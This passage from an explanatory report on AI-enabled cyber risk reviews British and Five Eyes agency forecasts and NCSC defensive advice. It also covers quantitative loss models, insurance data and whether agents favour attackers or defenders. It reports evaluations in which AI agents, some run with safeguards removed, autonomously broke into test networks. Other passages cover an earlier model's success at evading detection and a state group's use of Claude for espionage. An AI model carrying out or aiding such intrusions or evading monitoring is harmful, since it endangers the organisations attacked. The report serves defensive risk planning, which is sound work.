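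The reasoning behind the forecast matters more than the number because teams may still be relying on that reasoning. In 2025 the NCSC expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, because only they had the money, training data and expertise. AI companies ended up supplying all three. The Astra models that solved Zero Energy were commercial products with the safeguards off, and AISI did not have to train a specialised hacking model. An attacker's main problem is now getting access to such a model, which takes much less money, data and expertise than building one.

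The NCSC did warn in the same document that "technical surprise is likely". Time horizons also grew faster, and agents solved Zero Energy sooner, than AISI expected. Two British bodies that share information are a small sample, but their errors about capability so far suggest that security teams should treat official dates as more likely to be too late than too early.

### "Not years, it is months"

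On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, issued a joint warning to business leaders titled *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They said that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

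Events since the statement have been consistent with this forecast about capability. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, and agents solved Zero Energy just over five months after the statement. But the agencies did not give a probability or say what would count as a fundamental transformation, so it is hard to think of a result that would have proved them wrong.

ASD concluded that an organisation's assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. A team that reviews its risks once a year could therefore spend much of the year relying on outdated assumptions.

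Five governments signed the statement, but like the autumn's alerts, it is much closer to one piece of evidence than to five. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) has the same text. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* separately warns that attackers will exploit newly found flaws faster and at greater scale, though the agency belongs to the same alliance.

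Officials outside the alliance provide somewhat more independent support. Martin reports similar concerns from the chair of the Financial Stability Board, a G20 body that monitors risks to the global financial system, and from China's top intelligence official. Neither has a stake in the budgets of Western security agencies. But they have seen many of the same public test results, and a Chinese official has political reasons to call American AI dangerous.

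### Warnings and incident counts

On 3 November, Horne warned of a "real prospect" that cyber incidents in Britain would increase to an unprecedented degree within months, according to The Straits Times. "Real prospect" isn't a term on the yardstick, so it has no agreed probability. He said the increase would happen because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a new scale, and that AI had not invented new ways to attack.

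On the day of the speech, Martin said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly found flaws. But the NCSC later dated a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, so the rise was probably about two months old when people were still predicting it. An official statement that attacks have not yet increased is best read as describing the situation a month or two earlier.

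The rise was marked but not necessarily unprecedented, and the NCSC's published counts can't show whether Horne was right. Constantin (2026) states in *NCSC annual review* that the agency received 1,831 reports in the year to 31 August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. That year ended just before the rise began, so next year's annual figures will be the first to include it.

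The figure of 80 is also hard to compare with earlier ones. The previous review counted 204 nationally significant incidents, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* quotes Horne as saying in April that numbers remained "fairly steady". He meant about four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate, the total for the new reporting year would have passed 80 by mid-January. The number of serious incidents can't have fallen by 60% in a year if it held steady for most of that year, so the NCSC has probably changed what it counts.

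In the oldest forecast in the series, from January 2024, the NCSC said AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. Even a perfect count of attacks would not test this, because nobody knows how many there would have been without AI.

### Secret evidence and public incentives

Officials' access to intelligence is most useful on questions that tests can't answer, such as what a government intends to do. An intelligence agency might have read that government's messages. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that China intends to use AI against British infrastructure, and considers China the state best placed to do so. It also thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. Outsiders are least able to check these judgements. The Straits Times notes that Beijing, Moscow and Tehran have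 repeatedly denied similar accusations.

The NCSC's secret sources matter less for judging AI capability, because AISI publishes its results. But the NCSC knows a great deal about how British networks are defended, from the incidents it handles and from a warning service that alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of a possible compromise last year. It is therefore better placed than AISI to judge how many companies resemble Zero Energy.

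The NCSC has reasons to sound urgent. The public would blame it for missing a wave of attacks, but few people would remember an unnecessary warning. The warnings also come with new funding. Martin reports that the government has set aside £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find vulnerabilities across the economy and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents.

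The NCSC's clearest mistake was to underestimate autonomous attacks, so it doesn't seem to have exaggerated the threat to win funds. It may have a subtler bias towards concluding that AI attackers mostly exploit organisations without basic protections, because it has recommended those protections for years. The accidents during developers' tests are separate evidence for that conclusion, since most of those agents also relied on basic methods.

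### The advice of 1 December

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results in a post on the day AISI published them. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability" but not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

It then considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, a judgement AISI had avoided making. The most exposed are those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic protections, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding scheme for organisations that run essential services. "A proportion" is vague and could mean 5% of networks or 60%, but this is still an official opinion that current models could break into real companies. It replaces the 2025 view that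 skilled people would have to take part.

The agency expects such attacks to be detectable, which is little comfort to a company that watches its network only during office hours.

The NCSC also says that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date. This would include its own May 2025 assessment, which was meant to last until 2027 but became outdated after about 19 months. A team with a two-year plan will probably need to revise it at least once.

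The advice has three priorities:

1. Reduce what the internet can reach. Organisations should disconnect systems that don't need to be online, put many of the others behind identity checks or a corporate VPN, monitor what remains and patch it within hours.
2. Remove old systems. If nobody can scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, the organisation should plan to replace or remove it, and until then assume that an intruder may already be inside.
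3. Strengthen everything else, with passkeys or multi-factor authentication, tested backups, practised incident response and no unsupported software.

These closely match the actions in the Five Eyes statement. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) lists those actions: reducing exposure, patching faster, dealing with old systems, tightening access and preparing for incidents. The NCSC acknowledges that little of the advice is new.

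Ordinary incidents support the first priority more directly than Zero Energy does. The agents in Zero Energy effectively started with a foothold inside the network, so reducing internet exposure would not have stopped them. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a public-facing application or remote service. With fewer systems on the internet, an agent has fewer places to get a foothold, however skilled it is once inside.

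Patching within hours is the hardest part to follow. According to Martin, Horne said in his November speech that major technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. A hasty update can also break the system it was meant to protect, so the NCSC sensibly applies the target to internet-facing systems. Patching protects only against flaws already found and fixed. Agents capable of original research, like those in Zero Energy, may find others, which is a good reason to put as much effort into detection and recovery as into patching.

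## How security practitioners calculate the risk

The NCSC's priorities tell a security team what to work on but not how much to spend. To decide that, practitioners compare the cost of a measure with the losses it would prevent. The standard way to estimate those losses is

expected yearly loss = serious attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

### The expected-loss formula

Suppose a company faces 20 serious attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and a successful attack costs it £500,000. Its expected yearly loss is £200,000 (20 × 0.02 × £500,000). If agents let attackers make three times as many attempts, the expected loss rises to £600,000. If the company then halves the success rate to 1%, the expected loss falls to £300,000, which is still £100,000 more than at the start.

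The inputs are invented, and the result is a long-run average that no single year will match. If the 20 attempts are independent, the company has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of losing nothing in a given year and a 33% chance of losing at least £500,000. A firm that could not survive one such loss should give more weight to that 33% chance than to the average.

The first two terms must also use the same definition of an attempt. Automatic scanners probe almost everything on the internet, so a team that counts every probe as an attempt has to use a far lower success rate than one that counts only intruders who have found something to exploit.

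| Term | Evidence that informs it | What nobody has |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | Agencies' alerts, access to models, cost per success | A count that includes failed attempts |
| Chance of success | Cyber ranges, work on live systems, accidents during tests | Agents' success rate against companies with active defenders |
| Loss per success | Insurance claims, surveys of victims, past incidents | Whether an agent does more or less damage than a human intruder |

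Published incident counts can't fill the gap in the first row. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) looked for the number of AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms and found no public source with complete data. It also cites Verizon's latest breach report, which covers more than 31,000 incidents, over 22,000 of them confirmed breaches. That share, 71%, would overstate how often attacks succeed, because most failed attempts are never recorded as incidents.

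According to *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026), researchers have widely studied the third term, the cost of cyber losses, but estimates of their likelihood remain largely qualitative.

A rough estimate can be enough to make a decision. A measure that costs £50,000 a year and halves the attack success rate pays for itself if the expected annual loss without it is over £100,000. The company in the example would save money with this measure whether its true figure is £200,000 or £600,000.

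### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

AI can raise the number of attempts by making attacks easier and cheaper. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's method for finding which stages of an attack might become easier or cheaper. It argues that the main danger lies in the stages that used to take a lot of time, money or rare skill, because those requirements kept most criminals from carrying out complex attacks.

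Suppose an intrusion takes 100 hours of skilled work, 60 of them in one stage. An AI that cuts that stage by 90% reduces the total to 46 hours. The same 90% cut in a five-hour stage leaves 95.5 hours, so a high score on that skill would hardly change the total work.

Rodriguez and colleagues began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in real attacks, along with other incident data, and reduced them to seven typical patterns, such as phishing and attacks that exploit unknown flaws. They used incident records from Google's security firm Mandiant and experts' estimates of relative cost to find each pattern's bottlenecks, the stages that hold attackers up most. They then tested a model on 50 exercises that matched the bottlenecks. The method is meant to end with a score for how much the model would cut an attacker's costs.

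The model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50 exercises and only one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded 40% of the time at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and about 6% of the time at exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers work faster and at larger scale.

Those results are now badly out of date. The model could issue only 30 commands per exercise, a very small inference budget. The pattern has also reversed, so a team that set its priorities by the 2025 scores would have prepared for the wrong strength. The exercises came from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. In the company's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra was perfect at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but succeeded at evasion only about half the time.

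The method itself is still useful. A team can use it to find stages its monitoring doesn't cover, to have its red team imitate an attacker who uses AI, or to judge a defence by how much it raises the attacker's costs. A control that forces the attacker to put an hour of human work into every intrusion is a much bigger obstacle than one that uses up another million tokens.

### SaferAI's nine models

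Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate every term. Their team, mainly from the non-profit SaferAI, built nine models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from an amateur who sends phishing emails to a leading state's spies. Each model has four factors, because the team split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes per year. They calculated the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of all the steps an attack needs.

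They first used incident data, threat reports and an expert review of each model to estimate yearly losses if attackers got no real help from AI. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular benchmark tasks. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of real flaws from programmes that pay researchers to report them.

No data link benchmark scores to the number of ransomware gangs, so experts have to estimate the link. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then revise them. The study covered only ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For up to 50 combinations of factor and task, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. This took so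 much work that the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts for the other eight risk models. A simulation then drew repeatedly from all these ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

In seven of the nine models, the AI of October 2025 raised expected losses, most for amateur phishing. An AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks raised them further. No single factor explained the increases across the models. In the ransomware models, successful attacks on small firms rose much more than those on large firms, which suggests that small firms shouldn't assume AI mainly helps criminals attack larger ones.

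On the one model that both human experts and the AI assessed, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the AI's. Their probability estimates were fairly close, differing by less than 6% on average, but the AI's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Some of the human estimates were also questionable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently by overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

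In the models, AI *reduced* expected losses from espionage and from ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues said this was partly because the AI estimators believed the tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline. The effect of the narrower ranges is an artefact. The belief looks doubtful too, since Anthropic had reported a month before the paper came out that a state-backed group used Claude for most of an espionage campaign.

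Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't respond to it, and both assumptions raise the estimates. Cybench, one of the two benchmarks used as inputs, also quickly became too easy to measure further progress. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could solve nearly all of it.

### Models from 2026

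Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many developers' danger thresholds rely on capability benchmarks alone. They propose using a Bayesian network, which links probabilities so that new evidence about one quantity updates the estimates of the others. SaferAI's models use the same technique. The technique suits a security team whose evidence arrives in pieces, such as a range result one month and an alert the next, but experts still have to supply the links between the pieces.

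Other work starts from total losses. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a baseline estimate for the research organisation GovAI, puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* divides this into $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in businesses' losses and response costs, and $100 billion in extra spending on defence.

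In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) combine that baseline with results from The Last Ones. They estimate that open public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in losses, or 14% of the baseline. About 73% of the increase comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware, and the rest comes from more skilled attackers.

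Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are weak. They chose most of the inputs themselves, including the shares for each type of attack, and assumed that AI-assisted defence would have no effect. If it prevented half of the extra losses from the common attacks, the total would fall to about $43 billion. The large share for email fraud is also an assumption, so the estimate offers little help to a company choosing between better email filtering and better network monitoring.

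Averages are also a poor guide to extreme events. A July 2026 report on the US power grid, listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, describes a scenario in which a blackout affects about 100 million people for a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyber attack on a grid has caused. An electricity company can't use past losses to estimate how likely such a blackout is.

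### What insurers can see

Insurers' figures are not yet a reliable guide to the risk of AI attacks, even though insurers have money at stake and records of actual losses. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, yet AI isn't in the top 20 in claims data. Most insurers have no system for tracking claims that AI caused, so they record those losses under headings such as cyber or product liability. Allianz's Michael Daum calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but the current claims data can't confirm it.

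Cyber insurance prices don't suggest that insurers are very alarmed. In early October, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reported that cyber insurance was still getting cheaper despite warnings from JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon. If insurers had expected claims to rise tenfold, they would have raised prices sharply. But competition also holds prices down, and the rise in attacks that the NCSC dates to September had barely begun then.

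Some insurers, such as Coalition, expect AI to increase claims through more frequent email and financial fraud (Underhill 2026, *Coalition*). A criminal who persuades an employee to send money doesn't need an attack path through the network, so a rise in cyber claims would not by itself be evidence of agentic intrusion.

Unlike a single company, an insurer also has to consider whether many of its customers could suffer losses at once. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, each with a 2% chance of a £500,000 loss in a year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 20 claims, or £10 million, and will rarely see more than 35. If the 2% comes entirely from the chance of an attack on software they all use, the average is the same, but the insurer will have no claims in 49 years out of 50 and £500 million of claims in the other. Agents make the second case more plausible, because they can attack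 many customers before the customers install a fix.

The wording of insurance policies adds further uncertainty. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study of insurers' regulatory filings, which found that most do not address AI losses. *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) cites an industry report that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies not designed for autonomous systems. CyberCube, which builds risk models for insurers, has published a grid of six kinds of AI event and 11 kinds of policy, with all 66 squares left blank for insurers to mark as covered, unclear or excluded (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*). A company could fill in the same grid for its own policies to see which excluded losses it would have to pay for itself.

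NCSC (2024) states that businesses with Cyber Essentials are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. If the scheme caused the whole difference, it would cut the example company's expected loss from £200,000 to £16,000. The real effect is surely smaller, since careful firms are more likely to join. The figure also predates this autumn's attacks, though those mostly exploited the kinds of weakness the scheme covers.

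### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

In *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, September 2026), Dave Chismon argues that defenders can't use agents as freely as attackers can. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker whose step fails usually loses only time and tokens, but a defender's failed step can take down the company's remote access or break a business function, so a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

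Suppose a defensive agent takes 1,000 actions a year on live systems and 99.9% of them are harmless. If the remaining one causes a £200,000 outage, the agent costs as much as all the attacks the example company originally expected.

According to Martin, Chismon suggests that defenders start by using agents for low-risk work, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and offers five criteria for automating anything riskier: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. He considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem and tells organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way" in the meantime.

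The first argument for defenders is that they can search their own systems for weaknesses before an attacker does, using source code and network plans that an outsider lacks. They can also search a copy, as AISI did with its cloud platform, so that a mistake harms nobody. Chismon's objection is much weaker here because reading code doesn't break anything.

Defenders also control the systems under attack, so they can remove a server, separate two networks or plant a decoy account that no legitimate user would touch. An agent that searches exhaustively is more likely than a selective human to trigger the decoy, and the NCSC finds current agents noisy. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists hardening systems and improving threat detection among the ways AI could help defenders.

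Finding a weakness first helps defenders only if they also fix it first. Chismon's argument applies here because a patch is a change to a live system. Project Glasswing found flaws far faster than maintainers could repair them. AI therefore probably favours defenders in organisations that can test, install and undo a change within hours, and attackers in those that need a month and approval from several committees. The second group is currently much larger, and I expect Chismon to be right about most organisations through 2027.

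### Three modelling errors

The easiest mistake is to use a test score as the chance of success in the formula. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 60% of its later attempts. If the example company faced 20 attempts and lost £500,000 each time one succeeded, that rate would give an expected loss of £6 million. Anterola and colleagues multiplied the estimates for each phase of SaferAI's small-firm ransomware model and got a success rate of about 8%, which would give £840,000. Neither figure describes any particular company, but the sevenfold gap shows how much the result depends on the success rate chosen. A range result is better evidence for one part of the chain, the chance that an attacker with a foothold reaches the goal when nobody is watching.

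Treating attempts as independent causes a subtler error. If they are independent, tripling the example company's attempts from 20 to 60 raises its chance of at least one loss from 33% to 70%. But a 2% average success rate could also mean that the company has a 10% chance of having a weakness agents can exploit, and that each attempt has a 20% chance of success if the weakness exists. The chance of at least one loss is then about 10% for either 20 or 60 attempts, because if the weakness exists, at least one of 20 attempts will almost certainly succeed. The company would therefore gain far more from learning whether it has the weakness than from a better forecast of how many attackers to expect.

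Ignoring detection can matter more than either. Suppose that 5% of the 20 yearly attempts, or one a year, gain a foothold, and that the intruder then always succeeds unless the defender removes it first. The table gives the expected yearly loss for two lengths of intrusion: GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, and three hours, within which some real intruders gained privileged access.

| Chance of removal in each hour | 15.4-hour intrusion | 3-hour intrusion |
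|---|---|---|
| None | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| 5% | £227,000 | £429,000 |
| 20% | £16,000 | £256,000 |

A team that left out detection would overstate its loss about thirtyfold in the best case for the defender. A team would understate its loss if it assumed that its monitoring always works as well as it does against slow intruders. With the stronger monitoring, cutting the intrusion to three hours raises the expected loss sixteenfold.

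### How the assumptions change practice

Security teams usually base patching schedules on how long they assume attackers will take to exploit a new flaw. A team that installs fixes after 14 days is exposed for four days if attackers need ten, but for 13 if they need only one. That added exposure is a good reason to follow the NCSC's advice on internet-facing systems, even if other systems have to wait.

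Internet exposure matters more when attackers can check every exposed system. Suppose a company has 50 systems online, each with an independent 1% chance of a usable weakness. A human who tries five of them has about a 5% chance of finding one, while an agent that tries all 50 has a 39% chance. Taking 40 systems offline cuts the agent's chance to about 10%. Removing them hardly seemed worth the trouble when attackers were expected to try only a few systems, because a human who tries five of the remaining ten still has about a 5% chance.

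The same reasoning applies to credentials. Teams should now assume that an intruder will find every stored password and key, so they should delete unused ones, limit what each one gives access to, and make them expire. A credential that expires after an hour is of little use to an agent that needs it eight hours after finding it.

Monitoring has to work at night and lead to action. On the figures in the table, raising the hourly chance of removal from 5% to 20% saves £211,000 a year against the slower intrusion and £173,000 against the faster one. The company should pay no more than these savings for the improvement. Chismon's criteria help decide what software may do overnight without human approval. Disconnecting one laptop affects one person and is easy to undo, so a team can automate it. Shutting down the payment system should still need a human decision, so somebody has to be on call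 to make it.

Recovery reduces the third term, the loss per success, however the intruder got in and whether or not AI was involved. If tested backups and a practised plan cut that loss from £500,000 to £200,000, the expected loss for the company facing 60 attempts falls from £600,000 to £240,000. This saves more than halving the success rate did, and the 60% reduction holds even if the team has badly misjudged what agents can do.
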